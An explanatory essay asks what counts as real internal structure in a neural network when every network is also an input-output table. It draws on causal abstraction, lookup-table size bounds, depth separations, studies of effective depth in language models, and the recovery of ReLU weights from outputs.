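# What counts as real structure in a neural network, if every system is a map from inputs to outputs

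## The objection that any system is a map from inputs to outputs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the general layout, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs are good enough. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and return a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

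Researchers often call a neural network "deep" or "modular", or say that it "understands" a sentence or "runs an algorithm" for addition. These descriptions go beyond the network's outputs, and the same simple objection applies to all of them. A network pairs inputs with outputs, and so does a printed list. If the two agree on every input, it is unclear what the description adds.

### The parts of a network

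In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) present a small network, designed by hand, that shows the basic parts. It has thirteen units, each holding one number. Four input units each hold 0 or 1. Each of the next four units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. Another four units do the same with the numbers from the previous four, and a single output unit does the same with theirs. Each row of units is a layer, and the rows between input and output are hidden layers. The multipliers in the sums are the weights. Training normally sets them, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The numbers the units hold are the activations, and they change with the input.

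This network takes two pairs of things and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both fail to match, and "no" if only one pair matches. Psychologists have tested infants and chimpanzees on the same task with pictures of shapes and faces. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first hidden layer subtracts each member of a pair from the other and replaces negative results with 0, giving 0, 0, 1, 0. The second hidden layer does the same with the totals for the two pairs and also keeps the totals themselves, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. The output unit adds the first two of these numbers and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, giving 0.01. If it added the last two terms instead, the network would answer wrongly whenever both pairs fail to match. An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no", so the network correctly answers "no" here, since 1 and 1 match but 1 and 0 do not.

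A system's input-output function pairs every possible input with the output the system gives, without specifying how the system produces it. The thirteen-unit network takes four binary inputs, so its function has sixteen such pairs. A lookup table is a system that stores one answer per input and computes nothing else. An algorithm is a set of intermediate variables together with the rules for computing each from earlier ones. It can be drawn as a directed graph, with an arrow wherever one variable feeds another. For example, "check the first pair, check the second, compare the two results" is an algorithm. A network implements an algorithm when the network can rightly be said to run it.

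These distinctions resemble the ones that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982 between what a machine computes, the procedure it uses and the physical means by which it does so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply Marr's levels to neural networks. At the bottom level, which covers the matrix multiplications and the chips, they hold that researchers already know essentially everything there is to know formally. The procedure is what remains obscure. (Marr called the bottom level "implementation", a different use of the word from the one just defined.)

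### The objection at full strength

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, finite vocabulary. It can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so the number of possible inputs is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a finite table listing the next-token probabilities for every possible input reproduces the model exactly. The proof applies to any internal design, as long as the network ends by producing a set of probabilities.

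They also wrote out such a table for a small GPT-style network with a context window of three digits. They trained the network on a sequence of forty 0s and 1s, then prompted it with each of the fourteen texts that fit in the window. The resulting table contains everything the model can do. The table for GPT-3 would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries, which is too many to write down, but the objection requires only that such a table exist.

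The argument assumes that the model runs deterministically, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A user can arrange this by always taking the most probable token, or by fixing the seed of the random number generator. Public services can still give different answers to the same input. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which is that answers vary mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load. Engineers can remove this variation, but *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent. The assumption is therefore a fairly harmless idealisation of how companies serve their models.

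Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, gives an especially strong version of the objection. He compares a language model, a network with one extremely wide hidden layer, and a lookup table, all with the same input-output function. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains the theorem with pictures. Hoel's three systems have many hidden layers, one, and none, but their outputs are the same, or as close to the same as desired. Depth is therefore not a property of the input-output function. The same is true of modules, and of understanding if it means more than giving the right answers.

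Hoel uses the line-up to argue that today's language models are not conscious. In his view, scientists infer consciousness from behaviour, so a theory is false if it classifies identically behaving systems differently, and empty if it cannot do so. Whatever its merits for consciousness, this argument does not carry over to structure, because anyone with a network's file can count its layers without inferring the number from its answers. When the evidence includes the internals, two systems can be rightly classified differently even if they behave identically.

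### Three claims inside the objection

Much of the objection's force comes from treating three separate claims as one. Similarly, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds at least seven distinct claims in the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots".

For any system with finitely many inputs, including a pocket calculator, some table gives the same outputs. That table doesn't show how the system produces them. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) points out that a lookup table can implement any finite function, but so can other procedures. He finds the same ambiguity in a well-known description of language models as systems that stitch together sequences of words according to probabilities. Nobody disputes this as a description of the task, but as a claim about the procedure it needs evidence.

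Critics who call language models lookup tables usually mean a store of memorised training examples, not a complete table with a line for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. A store of memorised examples has no answer for anything new, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman argues that language models do not always work this way. One of his cases is a network that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. They removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, and the network still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time when they tested it on ordinary games. That result counts heavily against a store of memorised games, but not against a complete table.

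(b) *Many different internals produce the same behaviour.* Hoel's example is sorting. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, whereas merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them. Both return the same sorted list. Philosophers of mind have long used a related idea, multiple realisation, which holds that very different physical systems can be in the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* also explains why many philosophers came to think that behaviour is not enough to describe a mind. For example, Gene may believe that it is going to rain but leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet. Hilary Putnam's early theory of mind therefore used a "machine table" in which the output depends on an internal state as well as on the input.

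This claim is also true, but it gives little support to scepticism about structure. It shows that a system's behaviour does not determine its internals. Two systems can have different internals only if there are facts about their internals, so the claim cannot show that no such facts exist.

(c) *With enough freedom in the reading, any internals can be described as running any algorithm.* This is the most troublesome of the three. Anyone who says that a network runs an algorithm must also say which activations stand for which variables. If they can choose that matching afterwards and make it as complicated as they need, the algorithm may come entirely from the matching rather than from the network. Philosophers have made the same point about physical systems in general, in what they call triviality arguments. If the claim held without restriction, "runs this algorithm" would be as uninformative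 as "has a table".

Comparing the size of a network with the size of its input-output table helps answer claim (a), because it can show that the network is not storing the table line by line. Changing an internal value and watching the output helps answer (b). Neither test does much to answer (c) unless the researcher has limited the permitted readings in advance, or checks the chosen reading on new inputs and on networks that lack the structure in question.

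### Two circuits with the same table

Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits small enough to work through completely. Both use XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Each circuit has inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 and output C.

Circuit M computes:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

Circuit M* computes:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
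- C = D2

In M, the output depends on two intermediate values, one for each pair. In M*, D2 computes the output directly from the four inputs, and nothing uses D1. The circuits agree on all sixteen inputs. On (1, 1, 1, 0), for instance, M computes B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, which differ, so C = 0. M* computes D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, so C = 0.

An intervention sets an internal value by force and lets the rest of the computation run. With the input kept at (1, 1, 1, 0), forcing B1 to 0 in M makes B1 and B2 equal, so the output becomes 1. Forcing D1 to 0 in M* on the same input leaves the output at 0. The table below covers all the inputs, with four in each row.

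| First pair | Second pair | Normal output of both circuits | M with B1 forced to 0 | M* with D1 forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| different | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The intervention changes M's output on eight of the sixteen inputs and never changes the output of M*. Knowing the whole input-output function would not be enough to predict this difference. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's own. As an explanation of a system built like M, circuit M* has only behavioural faithfulness.

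The same procedure works on the thirteen-unit network. Let B1 be 1 when the first two hidden units hold equal numbers, and 0 otherwise. On (1, 1, 1, 0), both units hold 0. Setting them to 1 and 0 instead, which represents B1 = 0, changes the second hidden layer to 0, 0, 1, 1. The final sum is then −1.98, ReLU changes it to 0, and the answer flips from no to yes, as M predicts. M*, with D1 read from the same two units, wrongly predicts no change. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues base their account of implementation on this relation.

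The same two circuits also show how claim (c) can undo this result. Geiger and colleagues point out that one can translate M* into M by reading D1 as B1 and XNOR(D1, D2) as B2. On (1, 1, 1, 0) this gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, as in M, and it matches M on every other input too. No information is lost, because each pair of D values corresponds to exactly one pair of B values. But the translation changes the meaning of an intervention. To force B1 to 0 under this reading, an experimenter must fix D1 at 0 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that gives 1 when A3 and A4 differ and 0 when they are equal. M* then outputs 1 on (1, 1, 1, 0), as M does when B1 is forced to 0.

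Whether M* then implements M depends on whether rewriting a rule counts as a fair intervention. There is a good reason to think it doesn't, since the link from B1 to the output is already in M's wiring, while in M* the experimenter has to add it. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even such complicated translations as implementation in a minimal sense, and they attribute the feeling that M* does not really run M to ideas about good explanation. On either view, showing that a circuit runs M on some reading does not distinguish the two circuits.

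### What a criterion has to do

A criterion of structure is useful only if some systems fail it. "Computes a function" is therefore useless as a criterion, and so is "runs M under some reading" when every reading is allowed. One practical safeguard is a negative control, a system that is known to lack the claimed structure and so should fail a sound test. If the claim is that the verdict on the first pair helps determine the output, M* can serve as a control, because it computes that verdict in D1 but never uses it.

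The criterion must also provide information that the table does not, such as the effect of forcing B1 to 0. There is more to learn about a real network, because nobody has its complete table. As Geiger and colleagues note, researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, may want to know how it will act after further training, and often have only a vague idea of where the task ends. They imagine a child who passes the two-pairs test with shapes and faces. A psychologist who thinks she uses algorithm M should expect her to pass with shapes and arrows too, provided she can tell up from down, because the arrows only supply new values for A3 and A4. A list of her past answers gives no basis for that prediction. If she fails with the arrows, the psychologist was wrong to think she had a general grasp of "same" and "different".

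## Size and depth as evidence against a lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds conversations purely by lookup. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A large team could in principle list every one in which one party's lines make sense, perhaps by writing what a particular person would say. When a tester types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the tester answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

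Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, so if it isn't intelligent, intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its replies. Block allows that Martians with a very different psychology from ours could be intelligent, and excludes only processes like the machine's. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine is a lookup table whoever is right about intelligence, and the question here is what would show that a real system is not one.

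Block considers the obvious objection that a lookup table for conversation would be too large to build. Suppose there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them. The table would then contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible. That is a fair reply when the target is a definition, but it doesn't support the claim that an actual chatbot is a lookup table.

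Block also considers an amended definition that requires a system to reply sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. He points out that this definition is no longer purely behavioural, because the resources a system uses are a fact about its internals. For the same reason, size can count as evidence about structure.

### Counting the rows

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens has 50,000^1000 possible full-length inputs, or about 10^4699. A complete lookup table would need a row for each one. Even if a network had a trillion parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training) and each could store a billion rows, the network would hold only 10^21 rows, or one in every 10^4678. The shortfall grows with longer context windows.

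This count treats every row as taking up its own space, but tables can be compressed. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, works out how far they can be compressed. He imagines a black box that seems to compute some function, and supposes that we know the length of the program inside. A program that adds 1 to a number stays the same length however many numbers we try. A table has to contain every input we have tried and its output, so it grows as we test more inputs. If the box keeps answering correctly after the smallest possible table would be longer than the program inside, the box does not contain a table.

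Harwood finds that smallest size by replacing each input and output in the table with a code, using the shortest codes for the entries that occur most often. In a table with m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, the best code for an entry that occurs n times has log2(m/n) bits. The minimum size of the table is the sum of these lengths over all m entries.

Circuit M from the previous section is a small example. Its table has sixteen inputs and sixteen outputs, so m is 32. Each input occurs once and needs log2(32) = 5 bits. The outputs 0 and 1 occur eight times each and need log2(4) = 2 bits. The total is 16 × 5 + 16 × 2 = 112 bits. Repeated outputs take fewer bits to store, so Harwood advises testers to choose inputs whose outputs should differ.

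In his example, a program of a million bits seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, about 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. By the same formula, a trillion-parameter network that uses 16 bits per parameter would have to give roughly 200 billion correct answers, all different, to rule one out. That test is unnecessary, though, because the network gives some output for every possible input, and there are far too many inputs for it to have a row for each.

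The formula applies only to tables that store their inputs. An ordinary truth table puts the inputs in a fixed order, so it needs to store only the answers, which takes 16 bits for circuit M instead of 112. This makes no practical difference for the language model, since one bit for each of 10^4699 inputs is still far too many to store. It does matter for small functions, where the bound can rule out a table that would fit.

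A commenter on Harwood's post objected that tables and computation lie on a spectrum. A program might divide the input by some number and look up only the remainder. Or it might have a method for checking answers but not for finding them, and try every candidate. Harwood agrees that there is a spectrum, but says that in a real table one can point to the row for each input. His example is a program that squares the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a table of ten. He counts this as computing the function, because the program works for every number and the first step captures something true about the function.

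His reply seems right, within limits. A system too small to have a row for each input must treat many inputs alike or work out their answers by a shared procedure. But the procedure may be very crude, and a large part of the system may still be tables. Harwood concedes that anyone who wants to exclude tables from every part of a program must argue from the number of distinct outputs, which provides much less support.

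### When depth saves units

Limiting a network's size also shows what depth contributes. The universal approximation theorem says that a single hidden layer can replace many, but it puts no limit on how wide that layer must be. With a fixed number of units, some functions can be computed only by networks with many layers. Researchers call such a result a depth separation.

Matus Telgarsky's separations, which he published in 2015 and 2016, build on a function called the tent map:

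t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

Up to x = 1/2 the second term is zero, so t rises linearly from 0 to 1. After that the second term makes t decrease, and it reaches 0 at x = 1. The graph has two straight pieces, and computing t takes two units.

Applying t twice gives a graph with four pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls back to 0, so t(t(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so applying t twenty times gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 pieces. A network can compute this function with twenty hidden layers of two units each, or 40 units in total.

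The output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of ReLU units, each of which can bend the graph at only one point. With n units, the graph has at most n + 1 straight pieces. The tent map applied twenty times has 1,048,576 pieces, so computing it this way takes at least 1,048,575 units.

Allowing an approximation doesn't make the network much smaller. The graph alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,048,577 evenly spaced points. If a network's error stays below 1/2, its output must cross the height 1/2 between every two neighboring points, and a straight piece can make at most one of those crossings. The network therefore still needs at least 1,048,576 pieces and 1,048,575 units.

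Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed in 2016 that adding one layer can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. They found a function of many variables that a modest network with two hidden layers can approximate well. A network with one hidden layer can do so only if its number of units grows exponentially with the number of variables.

These results support the same kind of inference as Harwood's. If a network of 40 units computes the twenty-fold tent map, we know it has more than one hidden layer. But the inference requires knowing that the function is one of the difficult ones, which nobody has shown for the whole function that a large language model computes. It also depends on which operations a unit may perform. If a unit could discard the whole-number part of its input, we could multiply x by 2^19, discard the whole-number part and apply the tent map once. That gives the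 same result as twenty applications, with hardly any depth. A claim that a function needs many layers therefore holds only for a particular kind of unit and a particular limit on the number of units.

### Depth as running time

Layers are one way to count steps that must follow one another. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth for anything that can be written as a string of digits. A string's logical depth is roughly the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs close to the shortest possible length.

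A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are shallow too. Almost certainly no program much shorter than the results can print them, and a program that contains them prints them quickly. A deep string has a short program that prints it, but every such program runs for a long time.

The complete table for a slow calculation can be logically deep. Looking up a row is fast only because someone did the work beforehand, as Block's programmers did. But logical depth is of little use as a test for trained networks. It can't be computed exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a string. A long running time doesn't show that something is deep either, since a faster program of similar length may exist.

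### Many steps in few layers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, show how a faster route can exist. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, and an operation called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. The number of layers is fixed, often at a few dozen, while the input may run to thousands of tokens. On an input that long, the network has too few layers to carry out a procedure with one step per token by doing one step in each layer.

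*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can often compute the result of an automaton in fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. An automaton is a device with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. A simple one tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd by switching between two states whenever it reads a 1. Applying this rule one symbol at a time takes 100 steps for 100 symbols, but a single transformer layer can add up all the symbols at once and check whether the total is even.

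A general method works for automata without such a trick. Suppose the input is a list of 100 swaps of five cups, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. The method combines the swaps in pairs rather than following the cups, which leaves 50 rearrangements. It then combines those in pairs to leave 25, and so on. Seven rounds are enough, because 2^7 is 128. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length and a width that stays moderate. For a large class of automata, which they call solvable, the number of layers need not grow with the input's length.

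They rule out trivial solutions by limiting the width. A network of fixed depth could always implement the complete table by memorising the answer to every possible input sequence, but it would have to be exceptionally wide.

Tracking the five cups probably also requires more layers as the sequence grows. The argument compares two classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them. In TC0, the circuits have fixed depth, their gates can count their inputs, and their size grows only polynomially with the length of the input. In NC1, each gate takes only a couple of inputs, but the depth can grow as the logarithm of the length. Most researchers believe that some NC1 problems lie outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can track the cups through sequences of every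 length.

This limit applies to very long inputs handled in a single pass through the network, so it does not rule out 100 swaps in sixteen layers. It also does not apply to a model that writes out its intermediate results, because the model makes a new pass for each token.

To test whether ordinary training finds such shortcuts, the team trained small GPT-2-style transformers with one to sixteen layers on nineteen automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, including the one for five shuffled objects, the best of twenty training runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, but even a two-symbol alphabet allows about 10^30 sequences of that length, so they cannot have memorised the answers. More complex automata needed more layers, which is consistent with the theory.

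The networks did much worse when the inputs differed from those in training. On parity, their accuracy fell when the share of 1s changed, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. They probably count the 1s and have learned which totals are even only for totals that were common in training. Recurrent networks, which update a state one symbol at a time, kept perfect accuracy in the same tests. The researchers found some attention patterns that fit their constructions, but they do not claim to have explained how the networks work in general.

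A network can perform a hundred-step task without having a hundred steps itself. A shallow network may neither look up answers in a table nor run the obvious algorithm step by step.

### How far language models use their layers

Counting a model's layers is easier than finding out whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so researchers can remove one layer's contribution and see what changes in later layers.

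Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones, mainly in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded the largest relative change in what each later layer contributed. Later layers changed much more when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model than when it was in the second, although the effect on the next-token prediction was about the same. They then skipped layers only for the earlier tokens in a text and measured the effect on the later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. They interpret these results to mean that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next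 token.

They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. For twenty problems at each level of difficulty, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its influence on later tokens. The average did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

In another experiment, they trained linear maps that used the activations in each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to predict those in each layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative position matched best. The larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

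Csordás and colleagues conclude that these models do not solve subproblems in earlier layers and combine the answers in later ones. The shortcut results give some reason for caution, because if a network combines steps in pairs, doubling the number of steps adds only one round, and an average over twenty problems could easily miss that. However, small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, though they examined only four examples. Fixed use of depth may therefore come from how companies train language models rather than from the transformer design.

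Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on the layer where the change happens. They used three definitions. One finds the layer where additions to the running total switch from cancelling its contents to reinforcing them. The others read a prediction directly from each layer's running total. One of these marks the layer where the prediction's distance from the final one falls below half its maximum, and the other marks the layer where the five likeliest tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final five. The results for four base models on GSM8K were:

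| Model | Layers | Switch to reinforcing | Distance below half | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Each decimal is the share of the layers up to the marked point. Hu and colleagues describe the share as stable across model sizes and found no consistent increase for harder tasks or for models trained to reason at length. The differences between the columns are more striking, with the 32-billion-parameter model using either 73 or 94 percent of its depth, depending on the definition. One small reasoning model's share was 0.07 on GSM8K by the distance measure and 0.89 on a harder mathematics test. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, and how deep a model "really" is cannot be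 determined from numbers like these.

A low score can also come from how the measure is calculated. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compare the running total after each layer with the running total after every other layer. Their score is 1 if all the totals are alike and equals the number of layers if they are all unrelated. For models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the score was between 1.15 and 2.30, which makes most of the depth look wasted.

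But a model could do something new in every layer and still score below 2. Suppose a model has three layers, and each adds something completely new and equally large. On their scale, the total after one layer has a similarity of 1/2 to the total after two and 1/3 to the total after three, because the later totals still contain the earlier ones. The totals after two and three layers have a similarity of 2/3. Including its similarity of 1 to itself, each layer's similarities sum to 2 on average. The score is the number of layers divided by this average, which is 3/2 here. With L layers, the same calculation gives 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

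Fifteen of the sixteen models scored lower than even this formula predicts, mostly because different layers make similar additions. Gahtan and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove any layers are unused.

Similar additions might still be useful, as repeated measurements are. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers work in roughly this way. Using about 200 data points reconstructed from an earlier study of model size, they estimated that the part of prediction error that depends on depth shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3.

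The researchers also measured how much each layer changes the direction of the running total in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The first and last layers changed it sharply. The middle layers made small, even changes for 99.6 percent of tokens, and deeper Pythia models made smaller changes per layer. If layers built increasingly abstract ideas, one would expect simple inputs to stop changing early, but few did. The researchers think that most layers, though not all, probably make similar, imperfect corrections whose errors partly cancel.

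Most of these measurements come from models whose weights anyone can download, and none comes from the strongest commercial systems, where the results may differ. In the models studied, having many layers is poor evidence of a long chain of reasoning steps within a single pass.

### What still fits

A network's size rules out a complete lookup table, but it is much weaker evidence about what the network does instead. Block describes a computer that gives a person's replies by simulating every particle in that person's body. Such a machine need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so it would pass the size test even though it works nothing like a table or a mind.

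A large collection of narrow rules is a more realistic possibility than a lookup table. Block suggests that a machine could do as well as most people in a conversation test with a fairly small set of stored exchanges and a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines. If a sentence contained the word "father" and no higher-ranked keyword, the program might respond with a question about what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. This one rule covers an astronomical number of inputs and takes up little space.

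The same arithmetic shows that a network too small to hold the complete table still has room for many such rules. A program could ignore everything except the last two tokens and look up the next one. With 50,000 tokens, its table would have 2.5 billion rows. At 16 bits a row, that is five gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and the program would have an answer for all 10^4699 inputs. Its text would be poor enough to reveal how it worked. But a trillion-parameter network has space for a table of this size and for billions of more specialised rules that correct it. Neither its size nor its number of layers can show whether it works like that. The evidence on narrow rules in trained models comes from looking inside them and testing them on unfamiliar inputs.

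## What behaviour alone can reveal about the inside

Circuits M and M* have the same input-output function but different wiring, so testing from outside can't show which of them is in a box. For one common kind of neural network, though, the function usually determines the weights almost completely, and someone who can only choose inputs and read outputs can often work out what the weights are.

### Reading the weights from the bends

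The tent map, 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), is a network with two hidden units. Suppose we know only that the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and we plot its output for many values of x. The graph is flat up to x = 0, rises with a slope of 2 until x = 1/2, and then falls with a slope of −2 for all larger x.

A ReLU unit bends the graph only at the point where it switches on or off, so two bends mean two units. One switches at 0, where the slope rises by 2, and the other at 1/2, where the slope falls by 4. Each unit could be on to the left or to the right of its bend, and the four combinations would give the graph a slope of 0, −2, 4 or 2 to the left of both bends. The slope there is 0, so both units are on to the right of their bends, and we have recovered the formula.

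Other weights would give the same graph, though. Replacing −4 ReLU(x − 1/2) with −2 ReLU(2x − 1) changes the weights but none of the outputs. In any ReLU network, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. We can also reorder the units in a layer. No test of the outputs could detect these changes, so we can recover the weights only up to reordering and rescaling.

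*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extends the idea to networks with many inputs and layers. With two inputs, x and y, a unit in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the plane. A unit in a deeper layer switches along a line that bends where it crosses the lines of units in earlier layers.

For example, suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a unit in the second layer computes ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(y) − 1). Where x is negative and y is positive, ReLU(x) is 0, so the second-layer unit switches along the horizontal line y = 1/2. Where both inputs are positive, it switches along x + 2y = 1, which slopes downwards. The boundary therefore bends at x = 0, where the first unit switches on. The angle of the bend shows that the second-layer unit gives ReLU(x) half the weight of ReLU(y).

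To find these boundaries, Rolnick and Körding draw long random lines through the space of inputs and search each one for points where the slope of the output changes. At each point they find the boundary's direction, then check whether the boundary is still on the same straight path far away. If it is, it belongs to a unit in the first layer. They then follow the bent boundaries across those they have already identified, and each crossing gives one weight.

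They used this method to recover, with very high accuracy, the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Most layers were only ten units wide. In the second layer, the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

Rolnick and Körding also cite two related theorems. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that a similar short list of harmless changes covers every ambiguity in networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. Phuong and Lampert showed that for every choice of layer sizes there are ReLU networks whose only ambiguities are reordering and rescaling. The result doesn't cover every ReLU network, and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) looks for conditions that guarantee a network has no other ambiguities.

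### What the recovery depends on

These results need a continuous range of inputs. If we could test the tent map only between 0 and 1, we would never see the bend at 0, and 2 ReLU(x + 3) − 6 would fit as well as 2 ReLU(x). Circuits M and M* have sixteen separate inputs, so there are no bends to find. A language model's inputs are separate too, since no text lies halfway between two tokens. Rolnick and Körding's method also requires a graph made of straight pieces, which a transformer's attention does not produce. A company could also defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

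The network must also be generic, meaning that its weights do not happen to take special values. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) gives a simple exception, a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Its incoming weights could be anything, because nothing it computes reaches the output. The same is true of D1 in circuit M*.

Some exceptions are not rare coincidences. If one unit feeds another that is always off when the first is on, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on the output. Rolnick and Körding note that networks with extra ambiguities make up a nonzero share of all ReLU networks.

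We also need to know what kind of system we are testing. These theorems compare ReLU networks only with one another, and a sufficiently fine lookup table could match a network's outputs to any precision we can measure.

Even if we succeeded completely, we would have only the weights. The thirteen-unit network has 36 of them, and we could copy them all out without noticing that its first hidden layer compares the members of each pair. Researchers who download an open language model also start with only its weights.

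### Does competence require a model of the world?

Another group of theorems is meant to show that any system that performs well must contain a model of its surroundings. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best known of these in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something else steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

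In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the proof shows much less than this. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must give a fixed response to each situation instead of choosing at random. In the theorem, this set of responses is the model. But the response could be the same in every situation. If closing a valve keeps a tank at the right level whatever the weather, a valve that is always closed is a perfect regulator and would count as a model of the weather.

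In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved the stronger result that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, meaning a model of what affects what. In the 2025 theorem, the environment stays the same and the agent's goals vary.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be seen as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean estimates, within a limited error, of the probability that each action in each state of the environment will lead to each possible next state.

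They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The transition probabilities never change, and at least two actions are available. The agent receives a goal and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short, as a fraction of that best chance.

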